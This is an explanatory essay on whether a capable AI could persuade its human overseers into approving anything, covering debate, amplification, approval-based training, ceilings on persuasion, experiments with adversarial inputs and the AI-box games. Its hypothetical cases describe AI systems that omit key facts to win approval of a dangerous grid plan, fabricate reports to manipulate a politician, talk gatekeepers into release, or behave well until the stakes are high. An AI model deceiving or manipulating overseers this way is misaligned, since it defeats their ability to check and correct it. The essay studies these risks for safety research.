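# Could a Capable AI Talk Its Overseers into Anything? Persuasion as an Objection to Human Oversight

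## The objection and the oversight methods it targets

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people judge what an AI system says or does, and their judgements determine which outputs earn a reward and which actions the system may take. Many plans for keeping advanced AI safe depend on this oversight at some point. The persuasion objection is that such plans fail once a system is capable enough, because it could talk its overseers into approving anything.

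In a hypothetical case, a company asks an AI system to plan the replacement of the software that runs a regional power grid. The system returns forty steps, with a written argument for each. Step 31 switches off an independent alarm for six hours because harmless test signals would otherwise trip it and black out two cities. The engineer who has to approve the plan checks the claim about test signals and finds it true. She then asks about the manual backup. The system gives a detailed answer in which every sentence is correct, but it leaves out how long the backup takes to start. She approves the plan. With the alarm off, a fault in the new software could spread across the grid before anyone noticed, and the backup would start too late.

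The engineer did her job with some care, and nobody threatened or bribed her. She is an example of an overseer, a person or group whose judgement decides what an AI system may do or what earns it a reward. An oversight scheme is any procedure for training or checking an AI system that depends at some point on an overseer's judgement.

The case is deliberately undramatic. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* rejects the usual picture of persuasion as something like a salesman working on a reluctant customer. It predicts that people will benefit from trusting the AI, so the main questions are whether they notice that one item is wrong and whether they care enough about the truth to investigate. An engineer whose system got the last two hundred plans right has little reason to spend a week checking step 31.

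### Overseeing a system abler than oneself

People want very capable systems to do things people cannot do themselves, which is also why they cannot fully check the results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this point in MIRI's 2022 list *AGI Ruin*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work. He argued that if people can foresee every effect of a system's plan before it runs, the system is much weaker than people in that field.

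Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind start from a similar position in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at the human level, and they expect supervision to get harder as systems become more capable relative to their overseers. For sufficiently powerful systems, they therefore bring in AI to help human overseers. Humans stay involved because if people do not say what counts as a good result, the system or others like it will.

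All of this assumes that people's finding an argument convincing is evidence that it is correct. For example, when an experienced engineer is convinced by an argument, that is decent evidence that the argument is correct. The three schemes that the objection mainly targets rely on this assumption at different points.

Approval-based training trains a system to produce outputs that an overseer rates highly. Yudkowsky described a simple version in a comment on Richard Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021). The system writes an English sentence, and a person rates how good, valuable and useful it seemed on a scale from 1 to 100. Training then makes high-scoring sentences more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of turning a language model into an assistant, is a more elaborate version. People typically compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to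 predict their preferences, and the assistant is trained to produce answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. In both cases, human judgement enters through the rating, which records how good the output seemed to the rater.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue before a human judge, who rewards the winner. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a set-up in which the judge has to answer a question with two possible answers. In another version, two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's output and explain them to the judge, who might have missed them alone. The human judgement in debate is the verdict, which the judge reaches after reading text from systems trained to win.

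Amplification splits a hard question into easier ones, which people or AI assistants answer, and then recombines the answers. For the power grid, one person might check whether test signals trip the alarm, a second how long the backup takes to start, and a third how fast a fault spreads. None of them needs to read the system's full case for step 31. Human judgement enters at each small answer, and again wherever a person decides how to split the question or put the pieces back together. (Google DeepMind's term "amplified oversight" is broader and takes in debate as well.)

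### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. Writers on AI usually classify it by how it affects the listener's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reserves the term rational persuasion for influence with transparent goals, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades the listener's capacity to reason, and deception as manipulation in which the speaker deliberately causes false beliefs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead defines manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and lists the evasion of oversight among the possible harms.

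Step 31 fits these definitions badly. The evidence withstood the engineer's scrutiny, which sounds like rational persuasion, but her scrutiny was too weak for the argument. It is also unclear whether anyone intended to mislead her. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the general question of whether words like "manipulation" apply to a system's outputs when no human user intends to influence anyone.

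The objection hardly depends on whether the AI intends to manipulate, because a message that training selected for scoring well can do the same damage as one that a scheming AI composed. For simplicity, the definitions here leave intention out. Manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading the listener or bypassing their judgement. The engineer's case qualifies because the answer about the backup misled her. An attack is a message, or a series of messages, that makes an overseer stop judging faithfully.

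The extreme case is unbounded persuasion, the supposed ability to get any listener to accept any claim or take any action through communication alone. Threats and offers sent as text count because they are communication, but drugs don't. *The Ethics of Generative AI* uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's word "hypersuasion" for influence that is irresistible yet cheap to deploy at scale. People on AI safety forums prefer "superpersuasion". Some readers take that word to mean ordinary talk that somehow makes everyone agree, and find the idea silly, while others use it to include blackmail, bribery and lies.

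### The argument in four premises

People who raise the objection seldom spell it out. As an explicit argument it runs as follows.

1. For any overseer and any output, some message would win the overseer's approval of that output.
2. A sufficiently capable system can find that message.
3. The system will use it.
4. Every oversight scheme exposes an overseer to such messages.

So every oversight scheme fails against a sufficiently capable system.

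Premise 1 claims only that some persuasive message exists for each overseer and each output. The message can differ from case to case, so no single argument has to work on everybody. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^2000 possible 500-word messages. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and their number doesn't prove that any would work, but it makes it hard to be confident that none would work on a given engineer at a given time.

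So the objection depends mostly on premise 2. No system could try 10^2000 messages on anyone, so it would need either a good model of the overseer or a long record of how she and people like her respond. Approval-based training automatically supplies such a record, because every rating is information about what raters like.

Premise 3 concerns motive, and people disagree about whether it requires a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its overseers would reject if they understood them. Premise 4 makes the objection general. If debate, amplification and approval-based training all depend on a human reader's judgment, they all fail when that judgment fails, so they are not independent safeguards.

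### Who has pressed it

Yudkowsky has made this objection more than once, and with more argument than most. Item 20 of his 2022 list begins, "Human operators are fallible, breakable, and manipulable." In item 18, he wrote that a high reward does not show that the system acted well, because the system could also get one by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who assign it. In item 36, he concluded that "human operators are not secure systems" and compared human minds to a technology from the future. Someone in the thirteenth century could study the correct design of an air conditioner and still not see why cold air comes out, because the machine exploits laws that nobody then knew. Human minds are also complicated and poorly understood, so he expects a superintelligence to win by means that people would not understand even after seeing them.

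His comment under Ngo's post contains the fullest case for premises 1 and 2. He granted that the system in the sentence-rating scheme cares only about its score, thinks only about the current round, and cannot seize the rating button. He thought the scheme would still fail because of the listener. Human skill at telling good arguments from bad developed in a long contest with human persuaders, and he expected it to withstand about as much pressure as those persuaders could apply. A system that writes better-rated sentences than any person could is therefore searching harder against the rater than any person does. He concluded that a hard enough search will "break the brain behind it".

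This is a decent reason to expect a limit, but it doesn't indicate where the limit is. Yudkowsky supported the argument with a comparison to computer security, where a method called Rowhammer changes a protected bit of memory by repeatedly writing to the unprotected memory next to it. A programmer who did not know the trick could read the code and not see why it would work. Human readers may have similar weaknesses. But the researchers who found Rowhammer could experiment on real memory chips, and a system that can send only one message to an overseer it has never met is in a much worse position to find such weaknesses.

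Some writers on AI safety have come to the same worry from machine learning. Image classifiers can be fooled by adversarial examples, which are pictures with small deliberate changes that cause a confident wrong answer. These writers ask why people would not be similarly vulnerable to arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. One answer is that people judge by both quick intuition and slow explicit reasoning, and feel confused when the two disagree. That protects them less when both go wrong in the same direction, as often happens when people want something to be true.

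When Google DeepMind researchers summarised their 2025 paper on a forum, one commenter raised a version of the objection, writing, "I genuinely don't understand how anybody expects Amplified Oversight to work." The commenter doubted that humans could decide which debater was right, since people cannot do this even for "very obvious existing human debates", and said that no result on current systems could show that the method would keep working up to superintelligence. One of the researchers replied that any approach is open to the criticism that a misaligned AI might evade every defence past some level of capability, and that he was not trying to be robust to that. In the paper, Shah and colleagues also write that their approach "does not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable AI systems", because they assume that capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps as developers put in more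 computing power and research.

The words "sufficiently capable" make premise 2 almost impossible to refute by experiment, because a system that fails to persuade can always be called not yet capable enough. Anyone who wants to use the objection against an actual oversight scheme should therefore give some account of how capable a system would have to be to persuade its overseers.

### Which premise each reply denies

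The forum post *Levels of Superpersuasion* denies that great intelligence is enough to produce any outcome through a single text or audio channel. This contradicts premise 1 if the right message does not exist, or premise 2 if it exists but cannot be found. The post draws a comparison with chess, where a far superhuman program that may use only half its pieces will lose to a mediocre player. Similarly, a system limited to 500 words may be unable to get a mediocre human to do something monstrous. The comparison is fair as far as it goes, but asking someone to approve step 31 is a much smaller request than asking them to commit a monstrous act.

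Another doubt about premise 2 concerns timing. One commenter on the post *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* pointed out that persuasion has mattered to human reproduction for a very long time, while mathematics has not. Evolution should therefore have left less room for improvement in persuasion, and superhuman mathematics should arrive long before superhuman persuasion. The commenter was not sure of this, since language models already argue rather well. The argument also uses Yudkowsky's own evolutionary premise. If listeners kept pace with persuaders for that long, both may be good at what they do.

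Defenders of debate dispute premise 1. A judge in a debate also hears from an opponent, so the objection requires a message that wins the judge's approval no matter how the opponent replies. These defenders deny that such a message always exists.

Anyone who says that a well-intentioned system would not use such messages is disputing premise 3. Yudkowsky tries to block this reply in advance with his sentence-rating example, in which the system has no aim beyond the rating.

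The usual way to deny premise 4 is to control what the overseer reads. The commenter William_S gave Yudkowsky the example of a system that may output only single steps of a mathematical proof, each of which a human evaluates without seeing the earlier ones. He would not expect the system to compromise the human's judgment in that setting, because harder theorems need more steps, but not necessarily harder ones. He left open whether other kinds of question can be divided this way, which is what amplification hopes to do.

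In his own reply, Ngo accepted Yudkowsky's argument and agreed that debate eventually fails. He hoped it would fail only after people had used it to find a better alignment method, though he added that he had no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified. Shah and colleagues take much the same position. Neither they nor Ngo deny any of the four premises for a system of unlimited ability, but both dispute that oversight has to work against such a system to be worth having.

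### The strong version and the weak version

The four premises as stated make up the strong version of the objection, which holds that a capable enough system could persuade anyone of anything. The weak version holds only that a capable system will win approval for bad outputs often enough to spoil the training signal, even though many overseers often resist it.

Some simple algebra from Yudkowsky's comment helps to separate the two. Write U for the rating an output receives, V for its true worth and D for the rater's error, so that U = V + D. Suppose V and D are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero. Among outputs with rating u, the average true worth is then

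u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(D)).

If both variances are 1, an output with a rating of 3 has an average true worth of 1.5. If the error's variance is 10 instead, an output with a rating of 11 has an average true worth of 1, and the other 10 points are error. That output is still better on average than a typical one, which is worth 0. Under these assumptions, a noisy rater still picks out better outputs, and selecting more strictly still helps a little.

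Ordinary noise supports neither version. Yudkowsky's case depends on his claim that the rater's error varies much more in some regions of the space of possible outputs than in others. If so, selecting for high ratings favours outputs from those regions, and the top outputs are rated highly mostly because of error. That is enough for the weak version. The strong version also requires that for every overseer and every output, however bad, some message produces an error large enough to win approval, which does not follow from the algebra.

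Despite its opening sentence, item 20 of the 2022 list is mostly an argument for the weak version. Human raters make regular, predictable errors, and a system that learns to predict their ratings well will learn those errors too. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings, but adding raters does not correct a bias they all share, such as a liking for confident prose.

Experiments reported by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462* also support the weak version, since AI systems in them out-persuaded expert humans. The weak version suggests that high approval is poor evidence of safety when a system was trained for approval, and that past some point, more training against the same raters can make matters worse. It also suggests that somebody has to check the raters against something other than their own opinion, such as problems with known answers.

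The persuasion objection does not support the conclusion that all oversight schemes fail together. When the question is how often overseers go wrong, a scheme that makes them go wrong less often is an improvement, so the schemes have to be judged separately.

*Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that, in society at large, even modest powers of persuasion might be enough for an AI to cause a disaster. The AI would need to win over only a few well-placed people, and the essay regards the heads of AI companies as unusually easy targets. A friend of the author had objected that people, unlike software, adapt to new tricks and push back. The author replied that some historical dictators took power anyway.

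Whether an overseer recognises failed attempts to persuade her matters a good deal for oversight. Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that each attempt to get an unsafe plan approved succeeds with probability p = 0.01. With probability q = 0.09, the overseer recognises the attempt as deliberate and shuts the system down. Otherwise she rejects the plan as an ordinary mistake, and the system may try again. If it can keep trying indefinitely, the chance that it succeeds before she catches it is p / (p + q), or 10%. If q is 0.99, so that she recognises every failed attempt, the chance drops to 1%. If q is zero, the system eventually succeeds, even though she rejects 99% of its unsafe plans on average.

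## Degrees of persuasion and the case for a ceiling

The strong and weak versions of the objection require very different degrees of persuasive power. The scale below comes from the 2026 forum post that compared a limited AI to a chess program playing with half its pieces. The examples apply each level to the engineer who has to approve the power-grid plan.

| Level | What the persuader can do | Example |
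|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Convince people of well-supported claims, and little else | It explains correctly why test signals trip the alarm, and she believes it |
| 2. Ordinary human | Match a good car salesman, or a friend who badly wants something | It talks her out of asking for a second reviewer |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history and give someone new goals in life | She quits her job to campaign for AI control of the grid |
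| 4a. Charismatic leader at scale | Do the same to many people at once, with an approach fitted to each | Engineers across the country join the campaign, each for different reasons |
| 4b. Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means nobody understands | She approves a plan that she knows will black out a city, and cannot say why |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Produce any behaviour the body is capable of | A noise from the speaker moves her left arm by an inch |

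The scale's author would be surprised if anything above level 4a were possible, and very surprised if level 5 were. The scale mixes the number of listeners with the degree of power over each, since 4a extends level 3 to more listeners without increasing the power over any one of them.

The strong version of the objection requires something close to level 5. The AI needs only the engineer's approval, not control over her arm, but the claim covers every overseer and every output, including a plan that she knows would kill her family. At level 4b, some acts are still out of reach by definition. The weak version needs only level 2, or level 1 if the overseer is busy. A few true sentences about the backup were enough to mislead the engineer, and any competent salesman could have written them. A ceiling anywhere between levels 2 and 5 would therefore defeat the strong version but not the weak one.

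### Reasons to expect a ceiling

The economist Bryan Caplan asserted a ceiling on persuasion in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin had just granted that anyone's power to manipulate is limited, however intelligent they are. Caplan said he was confident that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself. "I don't care how good your words are," he said. "Words don't work that way." Wiblin agreed, and neither of them gave an argument.

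Caplan is probably right about ten words. A 10,000-word vocabulary allows only 10^40 messages of that length, and suicide must be close to the hardest thing to talk a contented person into. But an overseer may read for hours, and the system only has to persuade them to sign something. Earlier in the same interview, Caplan had estimated from Twitter polls that his book *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids* had persuaded its readers to have hundreds of children in total, perhaps more than a thousand. Wiblin, whose wife was pregnant, put the chance that the book had tipped his own decision at 10% or 20%, and said it had been a close call. So a few hundred pages can persuade people to make a twenty-year commitment, but probably mostly people who were already close to making it.

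Text also carries little information. A 500-word message from that vocabulary holds at most about 6,600 bits, which is less than a kilobyte, and a short reply gives the system even less information about its reader. The scale's author compares people to two computers that show the same picture on screen, although one runs Windows and the other Linux. An attack on one will usually fail on the other, and somebody who sees only the screen cannot tell which attack to use. If people are like this, a system limited to text has to use crude methods that work on nearly everyone, such as offering a million pounds. Caplan made the related point that intelligence is often a poor substitute for the other things a task requires, since even perfect instructions for a nuclear bomb do not supply the materials.

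But 6,600 bits is plenty to change one yes-or-no decision, which takes far less information than specifying the whole state of a brain. Overseers also partly control the size of the channel. A commenter on *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* asked why anyone assumes an AI will use only words, when AI systems already produce images, video and sound. Overseers who accept only short written answers keep whatever protection a narrow channel offers, which they would lose by holding video calls with the system.

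The most technical argument for a ceiling comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that some predictions are impossible at any level of intelligence, because the thing to be predicted is chaotic. In a chaotic system, small errors in what one knows about the present grow exponentially. If an initial error ε grows at rate λ, a forecast stays within a tolerance E for a time

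T = ln(E/ε) / λ.

Much better measurement extends a forecast only slightly, because the forecast's length grows with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* discusses an idealised pinball table on which the error in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. Measuring the position a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by fewer than nine bounces.

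Brains appear to be chaotic at least some of the time. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects experiments in which single neurons and small networks of neurons behaved chaotically. During an epileptic seizure, a forecast of the brain's electrical activity loses one bit of information every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Recordings of normal brain activity are ambiguous because complicated chaos is hard to tell from noise.

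AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to persuasion. A manipulator could look for a winning message by simulating the listener, trying thousands of messages on the simulation and sending the best one. If the simulation diverges from the real person within a second or so, this method fails and the manipulator has to rely on rules of thumb. AI Impacts finds it plausible that the ceiling on manipulation is fairly low. It also notes that it had not yet made an obvious check, which is to look at the most effective brainwashing people have managed on each other.

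*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments of this kind prove too much, because they would also seem to show that humans cannot make plans. A car salesman cannot predict how a customer's neurons will fire, but he knows that people who have just enjoyed a test drive tend to buy. AI Impacts accepts that statistical predictions like this may be possible despite the chaos. In one of AI Impacts' own examples, activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that handles smell is chaotic at rest but becomes regular when the rabbit smells something it has learned. If human brains respond similarly to familiar arguments, the right stimulus would make a listener easier to predict.

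Control also does not always require prediction. A critic commenting on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, another essay from the same project, points out that the ball's unpredictability does not show how skilled a player can become. A pinball player with fast reactions can correct the ball's path without a long forecast, and a persuader can similarly change course after every reply. AI Impacts concedes that an unpredictable brain might still be controllable, but argues that complete control would require corrections more than once a second, some of them microscopic and inside the brain. That looks like a strong argument against level 5, but a weak one against a system that needs only a single approval within a few days.

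A more practical argument for a ceiling is that language models learn about people mostly by reading, and get little practice at trying to change a real person's mind and finding out whether it worked. Hiring people to practise on would be expensive, and practice on other AIs might teach tricks that work only on AIs. Some forum writers therefore expect even very advanced systems to have poor social skills. But AI companies have enormous numbers of conversations with users, and a developer could train on those that end with the user saying they changed their mind. The shortage of practice data therefore depends partly on what developers choose to collect. It may delay very persuasive systems, but it doesn't establish a ceiling.

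Much human influence also depends on things that a text-only AI lacks. An employer can pay people, a friend can keep them company, and even a mediocre car salesman can offer a ride in a nice car. People send their mothers flowers partly because their mothers would be sad if they didn't, but they can easily ignore an AI that nags them. A newly built system without money or friends may well stay below level 2 in most matters as a result. A useful system would soon have something to offer, because people also want good advice, and a system that manages a budget for its users can pay people.

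In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted more specifically that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They also complained that in many tests of AI persuasion, listeners lose little or nothing by being persuaded, so success in these tests is weak evidence about dangerous requests. The prediction is plausible, but it offers little reassurance about oversight, because approving step 31 has no downside that the engineer can see and gets the project finished. Most bad approvals are probably like this, so the weak version of the objection could hold even if Narayanan and Kapoor are entirely right.

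### Reasons to doubt a ceiling

People have given their savings to swindlers, left their families for cults and followed leaders into ruinous wars. Humans can therefore reach Level 3, at least with some followers in some places.

Sceptics reply that famous persuaders owed much of their success to circumstances. Rasputin, the faith healer at the last Russian court, had influence because the imperial couple believed he could heal their son, and it ended when people he had not won over murdered him. Steve Jobs was famously persuasive, but he mostly used that skill to sell computers and phones. It is also hard to find a politician who rose to power repeatedly in very different political settings. *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* answers that luck cannot fully explain such success, since Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. It adds that an AI could back many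 human proxies at once and put more effort into those who made progress.

Selection matters more for oversight than luck does. A fraudster who writes to a million people can profit by robbing a hundred of them, even if the other 99.99% ignore him. An AI system usually cannot choose its overseer in this way, but a company that lets any one of a thousand employees approve a plan gives the system the same advantage. Cults and frauds show that effective messages exist for some people, whereas premise 1 is about everybody. Some of these cases also involved more than messages. One commenter pointed out that Charles Manson controlled his followers partly with drugs, which fall outside persuasion as defined here.

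Personal data could partly make up for the lack of choice. A fraudster has to guess what a stranger wants to hear, whereas an AI system with access to an overseer's messages could look it up. One forum commenter imagined a politician who spends fifteen minutes alone with each voter and, unprompted, says things the voter already believes. The scale's author doubts that tailoring messages to individuals adds much. Advertisers and religions already adapt their messages to different groups, and people may not differ enough for an individual message to work better than one written for the nearest of about a hundred types.

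Another argument starts from the fact that nobody's preferences are fully consistent. Suppose the engineer can choose between a slow plan, a medium plan and a fast plan, each a week shorter and slightly riskier than the last. She prefers medium to slow because saving a week seems worth a little more risk, and she prefers fast to medium for the same reason. But when she compares fast with slow directly, the difference in risk is obvious and she prefers slow. A system can get her to choose the fast plan without saying anything false, by having her compare slow with medium and then medium with fast.

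An AI could exploit this weakness without unusual eloquence, but only where a chain of small, acceptable steps leads to the bad output. An overseer can break the chain by comparing the last plan with the first. Inconsistent preferences about schedules also do not imply that any such chain ends with the overseer approving a massacre.

### Experiments with optimised inputs

Two sets of experiments tested more directly whether a machine can find inputs that steer people. Both used the method that worries Yudkowsky, an automated search for whatever produces the desired response, though neither used arguments or anything else most people would call persuasion.

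Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a simple game in which a player repeatedly chooses the left or right square on a screen and then sees a smiley face, which counts as a reward, or a sad face. Before each turn, an AI adversary secretly decides which squares would earn a reward. It tries to make the player choose one particular square as often as possible, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game.

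The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. They then trained the adversary against this imitation, because training it on real people would have taken too long. Finally, they tested it on 157 new people, whose choices it could follow during the game. These players chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards. The adversary had reached 76.4% against the imitation, so about three quarters of its effect above chance carried over to real people. It mostly placed the target square's rewards on turns when the player was likely to choose that square, and the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it.

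A shift of 20 percentage points is large for a psychology experiment. But the players had no reason to prefer either square, and the adversary controlled all their evidence about which was better. An overseer is in a similar position if she gets all her information from the system she oversees and can't run her own tests. Dezfouli and colleagues also report success in a task about holding back a response and in a game about exchanging money. In the exchange game, the same method also worked for training an adversary to bring about a fair outcome instead of an unfair one.

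In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether adversarial examples made to fool image classifiers also push people in the same direction. In the first experiment, 38 participants saw each picture very briefly. Their error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the altered pictures than with control pictures, which carried the same alteration turned upside down.

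In three further experiments, each with just under 400 participants, people could look for as long as they liked. They saw two versions of the same photograph and had to say, for example, which looked more like a cat, even when the photograph showed something else. The alterations were small, changing no pixel by more than 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. People picked the version the networks scored higher slightly more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two.

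*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* had earlier pointed the other way, finding that agreement between people and networks on such images fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of pictures and of possible answers. Veerabadran and colleagues used subtler alterations and stricter controls than most earlier work, so the small effect is probably real. But under ordinary conditions, people shown a slightly altered picture of an elephant still say it is an elephant. Veerabadran's team could detect the effect only with tasks in which the obvious content of the picture didn't help people answer, or in which people had hardly any time to see it.

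Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, said in a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, that targeted manipulation by AI was one of his largest fears for the medium term. He worried about video, audio and text generated live for his particular brain, and noted that a crude algorithm that only rearranges existing posts can already keep him scrolling on Twitter for two hours. His scrolling is arguably better evidence for this fear than the study's photographs are.

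### Whether a message exists and whether a system can find it

Premise 1 requires that a message can produce whatever brain state would make a person do a given thing. Arguments for unbounded persuasion often begin with a true but much weaker claim, that such a state exists for anything she is physically able to do. Researchers have triggered seizures in rats by activating chosen neurons, but they had to insert proteins that made the neurons sensitive to light and then shine light directly on the exposed brain. Nobody has shown that words could do anything so precise.

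Premise 2 also requires the system to find the message. It could search by simulating the overseer, by learning from other people, or by trying messages on the overseer herself. The chaos argument makes a faithful simulation unlikely. In the image experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues optimised their pictures only against neural networks, with no human involved in the search, and the effect was a few percentage points. Dezfouli and colleagues trained on data from other people, followed each player's choices during the game, and got an effect of 20 points. The tasks were too different for a careful comparison, but knowing more about people may well have helped.

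Trial and error on the overseer herself is the most direct method, but the risk to the system depends heavily on when it tries. During approval-based training, a system can produce a great many outputs for human raters, and clumsy flattery just earns a low score. But an engineer deciding whether to approve a real plan may see only one or two versions, and clumsy flattery could end the project.

Premise 2 is therefore much more plausible for the raters who supply the training signal than for a reviewer the system has never encountered. This is a reason to keep final reviewers out of training, but doing so protects them only partly, since most of the effect that Dezfouli and colleagues found carried over from one group of people to another.

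### A small advantage over a long time

A ceiling on persuasion matters less if a system can achieve its goals while staying well below it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician whose AI tries to make him distrust his longtime adviser. The AI tells him that the adviser is secretly undermining him. It fabricates a think-tank report with graphs showing that the adviser's past suggestions were poor, along with some of the angry emails he receives about an issue the adviser told him to ignore. It also helps the rest of the evidence reach him, including his chief of staff's observation that the adviser is often absent. When he asks for evidence on the other side, the AI gives him the weakest it can find.

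The politician also remembers ignoring the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, after which his state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. The post's author doubts that such an AI could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3 and thinks it would not need to. Each separate message in the story is at about level 2 on the scale.

Even a perfectly sensible overseer might go along with this. Suppose a system has produced n plans and all have turned out well. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, puts the chance that the next plan is bad at 1/(n + 2). If a check costs C and would certainly prevent a harm H, it is worth doing only when H is more than (n + 2) times C. That means more than 22 times C after 20 good plans, and more than 202 times C after 200, so the overseer can justify skipping checks that she would once have insisted on.

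The rule depends on past plans being a fair guide to the next one. This is reasonable if the system makes honest mistakes at a steady rate, but it fails badly if the system behaves well until the stakes are high enough.

Persuasion of this kind can also spread through a group. A commenter on *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* imagined an AI that is likeable without being especially clever. Several talented people become attached to it, and because they all trust it, it can coordinate them in ways they couldn't manage alone. They might improve its abilities, win over a politician who normally avoids computers, or discredit people who want to restrict it. The commenter noted that, so far, the people who grow attached to chatbots do not seem to be mostly the young engineers and security experts who would be most useful to such an AI.

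One critic of the politician story compared AI systems to human technical advisers. Such advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field and have political biases, the critic said, but democracies have survived their influence. The author replied that human advisers reach fewer people and leave most of the thinking to the politician, while an AI would also summarise his documents and filter much of what he reads. The critic then accepted that people would be strongly tempted to defer to very capable systems, but thought it odd to call this persuasion when it hardly depends on skill at persuading.

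The critic has a point about the word, and it affects what overseers should do. Training the system to argue less well would not have saved the politician, because he trusted it for its record of being right. A source of information that the AI could not influence would have helped him more. The engineer would have benefited more from a rule that someone must test the backup, however good the system's record is.

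## The AI-box experiments

The experiments with squares and photographs steered people without giving them any reasons. In the AI-box experiments, which began in 2002, one person tries to talk another into releasing an AI. The first plays the AI, which its makers have confined to a computer with a text chat as its only link to the outside world. The second plays the gatekeeper, who can release the AI but has resolved in advance not to. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to release the AI.

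People kept telling Yudkowsky that a dangerous AI would do no harm if its makers sealed it off and only talked to it, and that they could not imagine anything it might say to make them let it out. He invented the game to show them they were wrong, as he wrote in a mailing-list message in July 2002. If he could talk his way out, a far more capable system presumably could too.

The gatekeeper expects an attack and knows exactly which request to refuse, unlike the engineer who approved step 31. Gatekeepers should therefore be harder to persuade than most overseers.

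### The rules and the reasons for them

The first two games had only two rules, secrecy and a minimum length of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote the full set of rules afterwards, and says he had voluntarily followed those for the AI player in both games.

The gatekeeper must keep talking for the minimum time, since anyone can win by walking away from the keyboard. The AI player may promise anything within the story but may not offer real money or make real threats, because a win bought with a $100 bribe would not be evidence of the power of argument. The gatekeeper must also release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, because the dispute is about whether talk can change the mind of someone who has already made it up. Typing "You are out" in answer to some other question does not count, nor does accepting a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could use to escape. Both players keep the conversation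 secret and report only the outcome, unless they agree otherwise.

Some of the lesser-known rules help the AI player a good deal. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI and cannot consult anyone else. The AI player also decides how any test turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can supply one that works, and if the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. But the gatekeeper may resist by any means, including using bad logic, dropping out of character and flatly refusing to be convinced. Yudkowsky did not intend the game to be fair, and he wrote that if one side has no chance, that is a legitimate answer to the question.

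### The record

Yudkowsky played five games and won three. A forum user called Tuxedage later reported his own games in more detail, most fully in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013). The table lists the games for which both players and the result are reasonably clear.

| Played or reported | AI player | Gatekeeper | Money riding on the result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
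| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | AI player |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | AI player |
| By October 2008 | Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | Thousands of dollars | AI player |
| By October 2008 | Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace | Thousands of dollars | Gatekeeper |
| By October 2008 | Yudkowsky | D. Alex | Thousands of dollars | Gatekeeper |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | Leotal | Not stated | Gatekeeper |
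| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | None stated | Gatekeeper |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $40 | AI player |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $750 | Gatekeeper |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $750 | Gatekeeper |

Yudkowsky described his last three games in a 2008 essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*. Strangers had begun offering him sums such as $5,000 if he could persuade them. They seemed curious rather than convinced that no AI could do it, but the money tempted him, and he played once he had checked that they could afford to lose it. He stopped after two defeats because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. A later survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), states that he was "often" able to talk his way out, which somewhat overstates his record of three wins in five games.

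The results suggest that money helped the gatekeepers resist. Shulman, the only one of the three high-stakes gatekeepers to release Yudkowsky, wrote afterwards that he had tried to be indifferent to the money and mainly wanted to see the methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. But a large bet may also make the game less realistic. A gatekeeper could be convinced, within the story, that releasing the AI would be best for the world, and still refuse in order to keep $5,000. A real overseer's reasons for caution are mostly about the world, so an argument can weaken them.

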